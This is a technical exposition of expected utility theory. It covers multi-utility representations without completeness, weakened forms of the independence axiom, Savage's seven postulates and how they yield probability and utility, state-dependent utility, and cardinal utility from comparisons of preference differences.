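Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, found all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people, and completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a norm. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes both remarks.

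An agent with incomplete preferences may have a *multi-utility representation*, which is a set of utility functions. The agent likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q exactly when every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that such a set exists if the preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and meet a suitable continuity condition.

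The person choosing among holidays in the Alps, at a lake and at home might have utilities of 1 for the Alps and 0 for home but be unable to settle on one for the lake. If the set of utility functions gives the lake every value from 0.6 to 0.9, they still prefer the lake for certain to a 0.5 chance of the Alps, because all of those values are above 0.5. But they cannot rank the lotteries P and Q from the earlier example, because Q has the higher expected utility only if the lake's utility is above 0.8.

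This set of functions still carries cardinal information. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that the set is essentially unique. One can rescale each function, add constants, and add or remove weighted averages of functions already in the set, but little else can change without altering the preferences represented. Here the preferences place the utility of the lake between 60% and 90% of the way from that of home to that of the Alps. A complete ranking would narrow this range to a single value.

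Giving up completeness also means giving up one form of continuity. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) finds that models of incomplete preference lack either mixture continuity or the Archimedean property. The holiday example lacks the Archimedean property. The person prefers the lake for certain to a 0.6 chance of the Alps, because the two tie if the lake is worth 0.6 and the lake is better at every higher value. They also prefer the 0.6 chance of the Alps to staying at home. The Archimedean axiom then requires them to prefer the lake even with some small risk of staying at home. But if the lake is worth 0.6, any such risk brings its expected utility below 0.6, so the utility functions no longer agree on which option is better.

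With infinitely many outcomes, a set of utilities is not guaranteed to exist. McCarthy and colleagues prove that mixture continuity is enough to guarantee one if the space of options has countable dimension, but not always if the dimension is uncountable. Leonetti proves a similar result under a stronger continuity condition. For lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, this condition guarantees a set of utilities if the set of all outcomes is countable, but not if it is uncountable.

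If the probabilities are unknown, the functions in the set can be harder to interpret. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a system in which outcomes depend partly on chance and partly on an unknown state of the world. A set of functions then represents the preferences, and each function assigns a value to every outcome in every state. At least one of these functions splits into a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, but the others may not unless one strengthens another axiom.

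Hara and colleagues go furthest, assuming only independence and that every lottery is at least as good as itself, so preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. They represent these preferences with a collection of sets of utility functions. The agent likes P at least as much as Q exactly when each set contains at least one function that gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q. They interpret each set as a coalition of the agent's "selves", which can block the choice of P only if all its members rank Q higher. Even under these weak assumptions, the agent compares lotteries by the expected values of functions on outcomes.

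### Without independence

Dropping independence removes those expected values. A continuous weak order still has a V, but this is only ordinal.

Without independence, calibration may not yield a utility function. *Expected Utility* (Denti 2015) derives both monotonicity and substitution from independence, but some agents who violate independence satisfy monotonicity and not substitution. Calibration still gives each outcome a number for these agents, but the number can depend on the reference outcomes.

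Suppose an agent faces gambles between two outcomes, and gives the better one a weight of p² if its probability is p. The worse outcome gets the remaining weight, 1 − p². Let outcomes w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 0.25, 0.64 and 1. When the reference outcomes are z and w, outcome x scores 0.5, because 0.5² = 0.25, and y scores 0.8. When they are z and x, the score of y is the p that solves

p² × 1 + (1 − p²) × 0.25 = 0.64,

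so p² is 0.52 and p is about 0.72. If the first scores formed a cardinal scale, y would lie (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 of the way from x to z.

| Outcome measured | Reference outcomes | Score | Prediction from the z–w scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | z and w | 0.5 | – |
| y | z and w | 0.8 | – |
| y | z and x | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| x | y and w | 0.625 | 0.625 |

An agent who satisfies independence would match the prediction in every row. This agent matches it in the last row because w, the worse reference outcome, has stayed the same. An observer who knew that the agent squares probabilities could also remove the mismatch, since y lies exactly 0.52 of the way from x to z in the original utilities. But an observer cannot learn the agent's rule for weighting probabilities from calibration alone.

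### Nearly satisfying independence

If the mismatches are small, an expected utility may still be a good approximation. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, measure how good this approximation is. Let V(P) again be the calibrating probability of P. They allow V of a mixture to differ from the weighted average of V of its parts by less than some small ε, instead of requiring V to be linear. They also assume that preferences are continuous, that the best and worst lotteries are sure outcomes, and that a larger chance of the best outcome is always better.

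Some expected utility then equals V on all sure outcomes and differs from V by less than (k − 1)ε on any lottery with k possible outcomes. Conversely, if some expected utility equals V on sure outcomes and is within ε of V on all other lotteries, the averaging condition holds with an error below 4ε.

A second theorem relaxes independence more directly. It assumes that if P and Q are equally good, then aP + (1 − a)R is as good as some mixture of Q and R whose weights differ from a and 1 − a by less than ε. Its guarantee is weaker than the first theorem's. With three outcomes and an ε of 0.02, it keeps the gap below 0.18, while the first theorem keeps it below 0.04.

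The agent who squares probabilities is not close to satisfying independence by the first measure. An even chance of x or z has a calibrating probability of about 0.66, while the average of the values of x and z is 0.75, so any ε that fits this agent must exceed 0.08.

Some well-known violations of independence may be smaller. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair after mixing each with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence rules this pattern out. Using a standard model of such choices, with parameters that other researchers estimated from data, Chambers and Echenique find that raising the 25% to 27% is enough to reverse the second preference. This result covers only these four lotteries, so it is little evidence of how far the same people's other choices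 might depart from independence.

The size of the gap is meaningful only because both functions assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Without a fixed scale, one could transform V to make the gap as small or large as one liked. The approximation doesn't make the agent's V cardinal. It shows that choosing by a nearby expected utility never loses much value on the normalized scale, although the two functions may rank lotteries of similar value differently.

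Independence can also hold for only some probabilities. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) derives a representation in which a lottery branch with probability at most 1/2 contributes that probability times the utility of its prize, as in expected utility. The contribution of a more likely branch may not separate into a probability and a utility. Extending the formula to larger probabilities requires the further axiom that adding the same outside prize to two lotteries with matching branch probabilities cannot reverse their ranking.

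### Splitting independence into parts

Independence allows both the common lottery R and the mixing probability a to vary, but the two can be considered separately. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, no two equally good, and let w be the worst.

- *Translation independence.* If aP + (1 − a)R is at least as good as aQ + (1 − a)R, then the same is true with any lottery S in place of R.
- *Scale independence.* The agent ranks P and Q the same way as aP + (1 − a)w and aQ + (1 − a)w.
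- *Betweenness.* If P is better than Q, every mixture of the two is worse than P and better than Q. If they are equally good, every mixture is as good as both.

In the common ratio effect, a preference for $3,000 over a chance of $4,000 reverses when both become less likely, which violates scale independence. In the common consequence effect, a preference between two lotteries changes when a different outcome replaces one they share, which violates translation independence.

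Translation and scale independence together imply full independence. Scale independence preserves the ranking of P and Q when each is mixed with w, and translation independence preserves it when any R replaces w in both mixtures.

Translation independence and betweenness together also imply independence. If P is better than Q, then by betweenness P is better than (1 − a)P + aQ. Write P as (1 − a)P + aP, so that both lotteries contain (1 − a)P. By translation independence, replacing (1 − a)P with (1 − a)R in both preserves their ranking, so aP + (1 − a)R is better than aQ + (1 − a)R. The argument for equally good lotteries is the same. Neither derivation uses continuity.

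Scale independence and betweenness are not enough by themselves. Both axioms hold for a traveller who first compares lotteries by the chance of the Alps given that they go away, and breaks ties by the chance of going away. Lottery P gives the Alps and the lake a 0.4 chance each, and lottery Q gives them 0.2 each, with home otherwise. The chance of the Alps given going away is 1/2 in both, so the traveller prefers P, which makes going away likelier. If each lottery is then mixed half and half with the Alps for certain, the mixture with P has a 0.7 chance of the Alps and 0.2 of the lake, and the mixture with Q has 0.6 and 0.1. The chance of the Alps given going away is now 7/9 for P and 6/7 for Q, so the preference reverses.

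This traveller is never indifferent between two different lotteries. A weak form of continuity excludes such cases by requiring that, for any two outcomes other than w, some gain in the chance of one compensates for some loss in the chance of the other, with w taking up the remaining probability. A weak order has an expected-utility representation if it satisfies this condition, scale independence and betweenness, and if every lottery with some chance of an intermediate outcome ranks strictly between the best and worst outcomes. In the triangle of lotteries, betweenness makes the indifference curves straight. Scale independence makes them parallel, because shrinking the triangle towards the corner for w turns each indifference curve into another.

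Both axioms are necessary here. An agent whose indifference curves are straight but not parallel satisfies betweenness and violates scale independence. The agent who squares probabilities does the reverse. Mixing a lottery with w multiplies the chances of all better outcomes by a, and so multiplies its value by a² without changing the ranking. To see that betweenness fails, one can extend the agent's rule to three outcomes by weighting the step in utility from w to x by the squared chance of at least x, and the step from x to z by the squared chance of z. Outcome x and an even chance of z or w are equally good, with a value of 0.25. An even mixture of the two has a value of only

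0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

Betweenness must also hold strictly: a mixture of two lotteries must be worse than the better one and better than the worse one. Suppose a traveller ranks holidays by expected utility, with the Alps at 1, the lake at 0.9 and home at 0, and breaks ties in favour of lotteries that give the Alps at least as large a chance as the lake. This traveller prefers a 0.9 chance of the Alps, with home otherwise, to the lake for certain. An even mixture of the two has a 0.45 chance of the Alps and a 0.5 chance of the lake, so it is only as good as the lake for certain. No expected utility function represents this ranking, even though it satisfies scale independence and the weak continuity condition and never places a mixture above or below both its parts.

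### Trading continuity for independence

In *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, Qin and Shubik (2015) state Herstein and Milnor's axioms as follows: preferences are a mixture-continuous weak order, and if P and P′ are equally good, then ½P + ½R and ½P′ + ½R are equally good for every R. These axioms guarantee a linear utility function, unique up to positive affine transformation.

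Repeated halving extends the substitution to every probability that is a whole number divided by a power of 2. For example, the lottery ¼P + ¾R is an even mixture of ½P + ½R and R, and ¾P + ¼R is an even mixture of P and ½P + ½R. In each case, one can replace P with P′ in one half of the mixture at a time.

Suppose substitution failed at some other probability a, so that aP + (1 − a)R were better than aP′ + (1 − a)R. By mixture continuity, some lottery S would rank strictly between these two mixtures, and would still do so after a small enough change in a. But substitution holds at probabilities arbitrarily close to a, and there the two mixtures are equally good, so no lottery can rank strictly between them. Substitution therefore holds at every probability. Independence for strict preference is harder to derive, and Denti describes the proof from the half-half axiom as much harder than the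 one from full independence.

The Archimedean axiom would be too weak for this theorem. Suppose a diner prefers any irrational chance of steak to any rational one, and otherwise prefers a higher chance to a lower one. The diner is never indifferent between two different lotteries, so substitution holds trivially. The Archimedean axiom also holds, because mixtures of any two different lotteries include both rational and irrational chances arbitrarily close to either lottery. But the diner prefers a 1/√2 chance of steak (about 0.71) to a 0.9 chance. Mixing each half and half with a 1 − 1/√2 chance turns the first into a chance of exactly 1/2 and the second into an irrational chance of about 0.6, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

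A still stronger continuity axiom lets both sides of a comparison vary. It requires that, for any four lotteries P, Q, R and S, the set of probabilities a for which aP + (1 − a)R is at least as good as aQ + (1 − a)S is closed. Given this axiom, translation independence alone is enough for expected utility, even if assumed only for half-half mixtures. Scale independence and betweenness for half-half mixtures are together also enough.

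Translation independence is not sufficient with only the weak continuity condition. The irrational numbers can be divided into two classes so that changing a number's sign moves it to the other class, while adding a rational number or a member of the same class keeps it where it is. Consider an agent who maximizes expected utility and, when two lotteries tie, looks at the difference in their chances of one particular outcome. If the difference is rational, the agent is indifferent. If it is irrational, its class determines which lottery the agent prefers. Replacing the common part of two mixtures leaves the difference unchanged, so translation independence holds. But mixing both lotteries with w in an irrational proportion can make a rational difference irrational, which turns indifference into strict preference.

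| Continuity axiom | Independence axiom that suffices for a weak order |
|---|---|
| Some gain in one outcome exactly compensates for a loss in another | Any two of translation independence, scale independence and betweenness |
| Archimedean | Independence for strict preference, at every probability |
| Mixture continuity | Half-half substitution of equally good lotteries |
| Closed sets when both sides vary | Half-half translation independence |

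Hara and colleagues describe continuity as a regularity condition that no experiment can test, since it concerns arbitrarily small changes in probability. Relying less on independence and more on continuity therefore leaves less for an experimenter to check. But it doesn't help someone who rejects independence and accepts continuity, because Herstein and Milnor's theorem implies that anyone with complete, transitive and mixture-continuous preferences who violates independence must also violate substitution in some 50–50 mixture.

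## How Savage derives utility and probability together

The theorems about lotteries apply only when the agent knows the probabilities. A dice player knows them, but someone buying a house may not know how likely prices are to fall, and so cannot say which lottery the purchase amounts to. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) starts from preferences alone and derives both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Partway through, he derives independence as a theorem about lotteries from more general principles of choice under uncertainty, rather than assuming it as a postulate.

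### States, acts and outcomes

In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

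Each column is a *state*, which specifies everything relevant that the agent is unsure about. Exactly one state is true. An *event* is a set of states. An *outcome* is anything that may happen to the agent, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. An act may be a plan, such as "break the egg into the bowl and, if it is rotten, have toast", because Savage treats the choice of a plan as a single decision.

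The agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that nobody could carry out. These assignments include the *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. The agent's ranking of constant acts defines its ranking of outcomes.

### The seven postulates

- *P1, order.* The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- *P2, the sure-thing principle.* If two acts give the same outcomes in some states, replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes does not change which act the agent prefers. This makes it possible to speak of preferring one act to another *given* an event E, which means preferring it once both acts agree outside E.
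- *P3, stable tastes.* The agent ranks outcomes the same way given any event, except *null* events, whose outcomes never affect its preferences.
- *P4, stable beliefs.* If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do so for any other prize too. This allows bets to reveal which event the agent thinks more likely.
- *P5, non-triviality.* The agent prefers some outcome to some other, so there is a prize to bet for.
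- *P6, fine division.* If the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome x one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing either act to give x throughout one of them leaves the preference as it was. This makes the probabilities precise.
- *P7, dominance.* If the agent likes f at least as much as every outcome that g could give, it likes f at least as much as g, and likewise with "at most". The same holds given any event. This extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

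Savage introduces the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. The businessman concludes that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage meant this as a loose idea behind both P2 and P3, although the name now usually refers to P2 alone.

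If P1 holds, P2 is equivalent to a principle of reasoning by cases: if f is at least as good as g given each event in a finite division of the states, then f is at least as good as g overall. Suppose the division has two events, E and its complement, and let h give g's outcomes in E and f's outcomes elsewhere. Then f is at least as good as h, because they differ only in E, and h is at least as good as g, because they differ only outside E. By transitivity, f is at least as good as g.

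The case for P2 resembles the case for independence. Only one state will turn out to be true, so what an act would have given in the others seems irrelevant. Someone who values certainty can disagree. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, describe an agent who satisfies every postulate except P2. This agent values poor, fair and good outcomes at 0, 2 and 5, and scores an act by its expected value plus the probability of its most likely outcome.

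Suppose event A has probability 1/2. Act f gives the fair outcome in A, while g gives the poor outcome in three fifths of A and the good one in the rest. If both acts give the fair outcome outside A, f scores 3 and g scores 2.5. If both give the poor outcome outside A, f scores 1.5 and g scores 1.8, so the agent's preference reverses. The agent still has definite probabilities and always bets on the more probable event, but it has no utility function whose expectation it maximizes.

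P3 depends on how one describes outcomes. Savage imagines someone going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was far from water. Savage answers that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit or a racket. This protects P3 but makes some constant acts very strange, since one of them has to provide the refreshing swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water.

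### From bets to probabilities

Savage imagines someone holding two eggs, one brown and one white, who can win a dollar by picking one that turns out to be good. If they choose the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good. In general, an agent considers event A at least as likely as event B if they would at least as soon have a prize depend on A as on B. Under P4, this ranking of events is the same whichever prize is used.

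P1 makes this ranking of events complete and transitive. P2 guarantees that adding the same event to two others doesn't change how they rank, provided it overlaps with neither. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow would also rather bet on "rain or sun" than on "snow or sun", because both new bets pay if it is sunny. P3 ensures that no event ranks below an impossible one.

Bruno de Finetti asked whether every such ranking of finitely many events agrees with some assignment of probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that the answer is no. Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, adapts their example to preferences. There are five states, and the agent's ranking of events includes these comparisons:

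| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

Each state appears equally often in both columns, so the two columns have the same total under any assignment of probabilities. But every event on the left would need a higher probability than the one beside it. The agent's full preferences still satisfy both the sure-thing principle and P4.

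P6 excludes such cases. Savage defends it by asking the reader to imagine preferring a bet on C to a bet on B, and then tossing a coin (not necessarily a fair one) many times. With enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that the reader would still prefer the bet on C to a bet on "B or this sequence".

P6 implies that one can split any event into two equally likely parts, and therefore divide the states into 2, 4, 8 or any larger power of 2 equally likely events. Suppose an agent considers rain more likely than any 307 of 1,024 equally likely events together, but less likely than any 308. Its probability for rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.300 and 0.301. Finer divisions narrow the range to a single number. Any probabilities that fit the agent's ranking must obey these bounds, so only one set of probabilities fits.

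### From acts to lotteries

Once events have probabilities, each act with finitely many outcomes corresponds to a lottery. Savage next shows that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that correspond to the same lottery.

Suppose B and C are equally likely events that do not overlap, and an act gives x in B and y in C. The agent is indifferent between this act and one that swaps the two outcomes. By P2, the comparison between the two acts does not depend on what they both give outside B and C, so let both give y there. If x is better than y, the original act is now a bet on B and the swapped act is a bet on C, with the same prize. If y is better, they are bets on the complements of B and C, which are also equally likely. Repeated swaps can turn an act into any other act with the same lottery, because P6 lets us cut events into pieces of matching probability.

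To derive independence, let f and g be acts that correspond to lotteries P and Q. Let D be an event with probability a in which f and g each give their outcomes in the same proportions as they do overall. If we keep f and g unchanged in D and make them identical elsewhere, with outcomes distributed as in R, the modified acts correspond to the mixtures aP + (1 − a)R and aQ + (1 − a)R. These acts agree outside D, so by P2 the preference between them does not depend on R. This is translation independence, the part of independence that allows the common lottery to vary.

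We still have to show that the agent ranks f and g the same way given D as it does overall. If a is 1/3, we can divide the states into three equally likely events, each with the same proportions of outcomes as the whole. Since only lotteries matter, the preference between f and g is the same given each of these events, so, reasoning by cases, we can conclude that it is also the same overall. This argument works for any rational a. For irrational values, Savage uses P6, which ensures that a small enough change to an event cannot overturn a strict preference.

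P6 also provides continuity, so preferences over lotteries now satisfy all the assumptions of the earlier theorem, and Savage finishes with a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. If an act gives outcomes x1, …, xn in events E1, …, En, its value is

P(E1)·u(x1) + … + P(En)·u(xn),

where P(E) is now the probability of event E. The probabilities are unique, and u is unique up to positive affine transformation. Someone who rejects independence must therefore reject one of Savage's postulates as well, and critics usually choose P2.

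### What the sure-thing principle does alone

P2 is essential to the derivation, but by itself it proves much less. According to Fishburn and Wakker, a continuous weak order over acts satisfies the sure-thing principle exactly when some sum of the form

V1(x1) + V2(x2) + … + Vn(xn)

represents it, where xj is the outcome in event Ej. This is a theorem of Debreu's, and it requires at least three events that can affect preferences. The same condition allows economists to add up the values of the goods in a basket, with events in place of goods.

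In the sum, each event has its own function Vj, and these functions need not be related. Expected utility is the special case in which every Vj is the same function u multiplied by the probability of Ej. Harju and colleagues give an example between these two cases. A poor outcome is worth 0 and a good one 3 in every state, but a fair outcome is worth 1 in one half of the states and 2 in the other. If winning a bet yields the good outcome and losing yields the poor one, the agent is indifferent about which half to bet on. If winning yields the fair outcome instead, the agent prefers the half where it is worth 2. This agent satisfies P2 and P3 but violates P4, so its bets don't yield a single ranking of events by likelihood.

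If the probabilities are known, however, the sure-thing principle is as strong as independence. Fishburn and Wakker assume that agents are indifferent between acts with the same lottery, and that one can always divide events further. If n events each have probability 1/n, rearranging an act's outcomes among them leaves its lottery unchanged, so it cannot change the sum. The functions V1, …, Vn must then differ only by constants, and the sum becomes an expected utility. Continuity extends this to events with other probabilities. Conversely, independence implies expected utility, which implies the sure-thing principle because the shared outcomes cancel.

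The proof is less elementary than many people have assumed, since it relies on equally likely events and on continuity. It also shows what P2 needs from elsewhere to become independence, namely that the agent cares only about an act's lottery. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate the connection with a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. The prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Probability 0.89 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.01 |
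|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| f′ | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| g′ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer f to g but g′ to f′. The two acts in each choice have the same first column, and only that column changes between the choices, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. But Allais described lotteries, and the table assigns their prizes to particular events. We can infer how an agent would rank these four acts from its choices between lotteries only if it is indifferent between acts with the same lottery. Rank-dependent theories, which allow Allais's pattern, keep the sure-thing principle only for acts whose prizes rank the states in the same order.

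### Probability and state-dependent utility

Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains why no choice between acts can confirm this assumption. Suppose rain and dry weather are two events in a larger set of states. Here are two accounts of the same agent:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
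| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Utility of poor, fair and good outcomes if it rains | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 2.5, 6.25 |
| Utility of poor, fair and good outcomes if it is dry | 0, 4, 10 | 0, 10, 25 |
| Value of "good if it rains, poor if dry" | 5 | 5 |
| Value of "fair either way" | 4 | 4 |

In account A, the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and cares about outcomes equally in both. In account B, the agent thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather but cares four times as much about outcomes when it is dry. Every act has the same value in both accounts, because its value depends on the product of probability and utility in each state. The preferences are therefore identical, and they satisfy all of Savage's postulates under either account. P3 and P4 exclude some forms of state-dependent utility, but not this one.

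The same method works for any probabilities that give both events some chance. It even prevents us from telling whether an agent considers an event impossible. Someone whose choices ignore what happens after a meteor strike may be certain that there won't be one, or may not care which outcome they get if there is one.

Utility can depend on the state. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The convertible is more fragile, and is worth having only if he can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. One can make the holiday part of the outcome, as with the swim at the picnic, but Savage admits that in practice the "outcomes" people consider are nearly always uncertain prospects themselves.

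In both accounts, the fair outcome's utility is 40% of the way from the poor outcome's to the good outcome's, whether or not it rains. Baccelli notes that, for non-null events, utility differences within each state compare the same way in all such accounts. The agent's preferences therefore determine a cardinal utility within each state, but they determine the agent's beliefs only if we add the convention that utility does not vary between states. This resembles the earlier finding that von Neumann and Morgenstern's u is cardinal only relative to the expected-utility form.

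### Which postulates are necessary

Any agent who maximizes expected utility with a non-constant utility function satisfies P1 to P5, but not necessarily P6. An agent whose only uncertainty is the roll of a fair die may have well-defined probabilities and utilities, but it violates P6 because no possible event has a probability below 1/6. P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states. It is a *structural* assumption, which makes the problem rich enough for choices to determine exact numbers. Other systems assume a rich set of outcomes instead, including one of Wakker's that relies mainly on a single condition about trade-offs.

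Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first excludes infinite sequences of non-overlapping, equally likely, non-null events, and is necessary for probabilities to exist. The second, *solvability*, applies when an act f is worse than g but would become better than g if one of its outcomes improved throughout some event. It requires that improving the outcome on just part of that event can make the two acts equally good. Solvability still excludes many finite cases, but it allows the fair die if outcomes have only two levels of value.

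Abdellaoui and Wakker's proof also does without lotteries. Let M be a very good outcome and m a very bad one, and suppose an act gives x in event E. By solvability, E has a part for which giving M there and m in the rest of E is as good as giving x throughout E. Abdellaoui and Wakker show that, for a given x, this part has the same share of E's probability whatever E is, and they take that share as u(x). By the sure-thing principle, the agent is indifferent to the replacement whatever the act gives outside E. Replacing each outcome in this way turns the act into a bet that gives either M or m, and the probability of M is the original act's expected utility. This is the calibration method from the proof for lotteries, with the sure-thing principle in place of substitution.

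P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many outcomes. Harju and colleagues adapt an example of Savage's in which states and outcomes are both the positive integers, and each state has probability 0. The agent dislikes outcome 1 and is indifferent among all higher outcomes. The agent also gives an act a bonus equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the outcome exceeds n.

Let g give each state's number as the outcome, and let f do the same for even-numbered states but give 2 for odd-numbered ones. The bonus is 1 for g and 1/2 for f, so the agent prefers g. But no single outcome carries a bonus, so the agent also prefers f to every outcome that g could give, which violates P7. On acts with finitely many outcomes there is no bonus, and the agent maximizes expected utility. With P7 included, however, the postulates together imply that utility is bounded, which Savage noted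 in the 1972 edition that he and Fishburn had discovered, to his surprise.

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that Savage's postulate P3 follows from the others, which nobody seems to have noticed for more than six decades. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected how the paper had stated P5 and P6, but the result doesn't depend on either postulate.

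P3 can be derived from P1, P2, P4 and P7. There are two ways to violate it. First, an agent could prefer y to x given an event E, although y is no better than x overall. The agent would then prefer an act that gives y in E and x otherwise to getting x for certain. This violates P7, because x is at least as good as both outcomes of the act. Second, the agent could prefer x to y overall but be indifferent between them given E. Staking x on E is then no better than staking it on an impossible event, and by P4 the same is true of every prize. All outcomes are therefore equally good given E, and by P7 so are all acts. This makes E null, and P3 does not apply to null events.

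P3 is redundant only in the presence of P7, which theorists usually drop when they consider only acts with finitely many outcomes. P3 is then needed, because without it an agent could calculate expected utilities with a weight of 1.25 for dry weather and −0.25 for rain, and so prefer worse outcomes when it rains. Harju and colleagues show that P3 is the only redundant postulate in the full system by constructing, for each of the other six, an agent who violates it and satisfies the rest.

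### Other routes and a comparison

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a joint derivation of utility and probability in the opposite order to Savage's. He began with an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. An agent who prefers one of two prizes shows this by not caring which prize they get if the event happens and which they get if it doesn't. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between a bet that gives w if the event happens and z if it doesn't, and a bet that gives x if it happens and y if it doesn't. Then going from w to x changes utility by the same amount as going from y to z. Having measured utilities this way, Ramsey could find the probability of any other event from the bets the agent accepts on it.

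In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined known and unknown probabilities. Their acts are like bets on a horse race in which the prizes are spins of a roulette wheel, so each state leads to a lottery. As Baccelli and Hartmann summarize it, they assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for these acts, non-triviality, and dominance, which says that an act with a lottery at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield a sum of expected utilities, one for each state. Dominance then implies that the utility functions in all states that matter are positive multiples of a single function u, apart from added constants. These multiples, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities. The approach works with finitely many states, which helps to explain why economists now use it more than Savage's. But Anscombe and Aumann assume independence,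 whereas Savage derives it. According to Baccelli, state-dependent utility is as much of a problem for their probabilities, and for Ramsey's, as it is for Savage's.

| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Jensen | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | classes of equally good lotteries | lotteries | acts |
| Source of probabilities | given | given | derived from bets |
| Ordering | complete and transitive | complete and transitive | complete and transitive (P1) |
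| Status of independence | implicit in mixing classes | assumed for strict preference | derived for lotteries, mainly from the sure-thing principle (P2) |
| Continuity | some mixture of a better and a worse class lies above, and another below, any class between them | Archimedean axiom | fine division of states (P6) |
| Further assumptions | a mixture lies between its parts; mixing obeys the arithmetic of chances | none | P4 and P5; P7 for infinitely many outcomes; P3 if P7 is dropped |
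| Utility | unique up to positive affine transformation, within the expected-utility form | the same | the same, if utility does not depend on the state; bounded if P7 holds |
| Probability | not derived | not derived | unique, if utility does not depend on the state |

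## Cardinal utility from preference differences and trade-offs

Savage's method, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, measures utility through choices with uncertain results. An older approach compares the sizes of improvements, without involving uncertainty. For instance, a person may be able to tell that moving from a shared room to their own flat would matter more to them than moving from the flat to a house. If such judgements satisfy certain conditions, they determine a cardinal utility function without any axiom about lotteries.

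### Comparing differences directly

Pareto considered this possibility in 1909 and dismissed it because he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Baccelli and Mongin trace how others took it up. Ragnar Frisch formalized comparisons between changes in 1926, and Oskar Lange argued in 1934 that they would make utility cardinal. Lange's proof was unsound, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supplied axioms that imply Lange's conclusion. The notion is still in use. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2023) defines cardinal utility equivalently to Frisch.

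Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a compact set of axioms for comparing preference differences:

- *Order.* The comparisons are complete and transitive.
- *Reversal.* If the agent prefers w to x at least as much as y to z, then going back from w to x is at least as great a loss as going back from y to z.
- *Concatenation.* If the step from b to a is at least as great as the step from b′ to a′, and the step from c to b is at least as great as the step from c′ to b′, then the whole move from c to a is at least as great as the whole move from c′ to a′.
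- *Continuity.* Small enough changes in the options never overturn a strict comparison.

If the options form a continuum, such as amounts of money, these axioms hold exactly when there is a continuous function u such that the agent prefers w to x at least as much as y to z if and only if

u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Within this form, u is unique up to positive affine transformation. One can find u by looking for midpoints. Suppose someone says that going from 0 to 40 euros is as great an improvement as going from 40 to 100. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, this gives u(40) = 0.5. If 18 euros is midway between 0 and 40, and 68 is midway between 40 and 100, their utilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The axioms then require 40 to be midway between 18 and 68 as well, which one can check by asking the person.

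With only a few options, the order of the differences determines u much less precisely. Bouyssou and Vansnick give an example with three options in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 put all the differences in the same order as utilities of 0, 1 and 4, but neither set is an affine transformation of the other.

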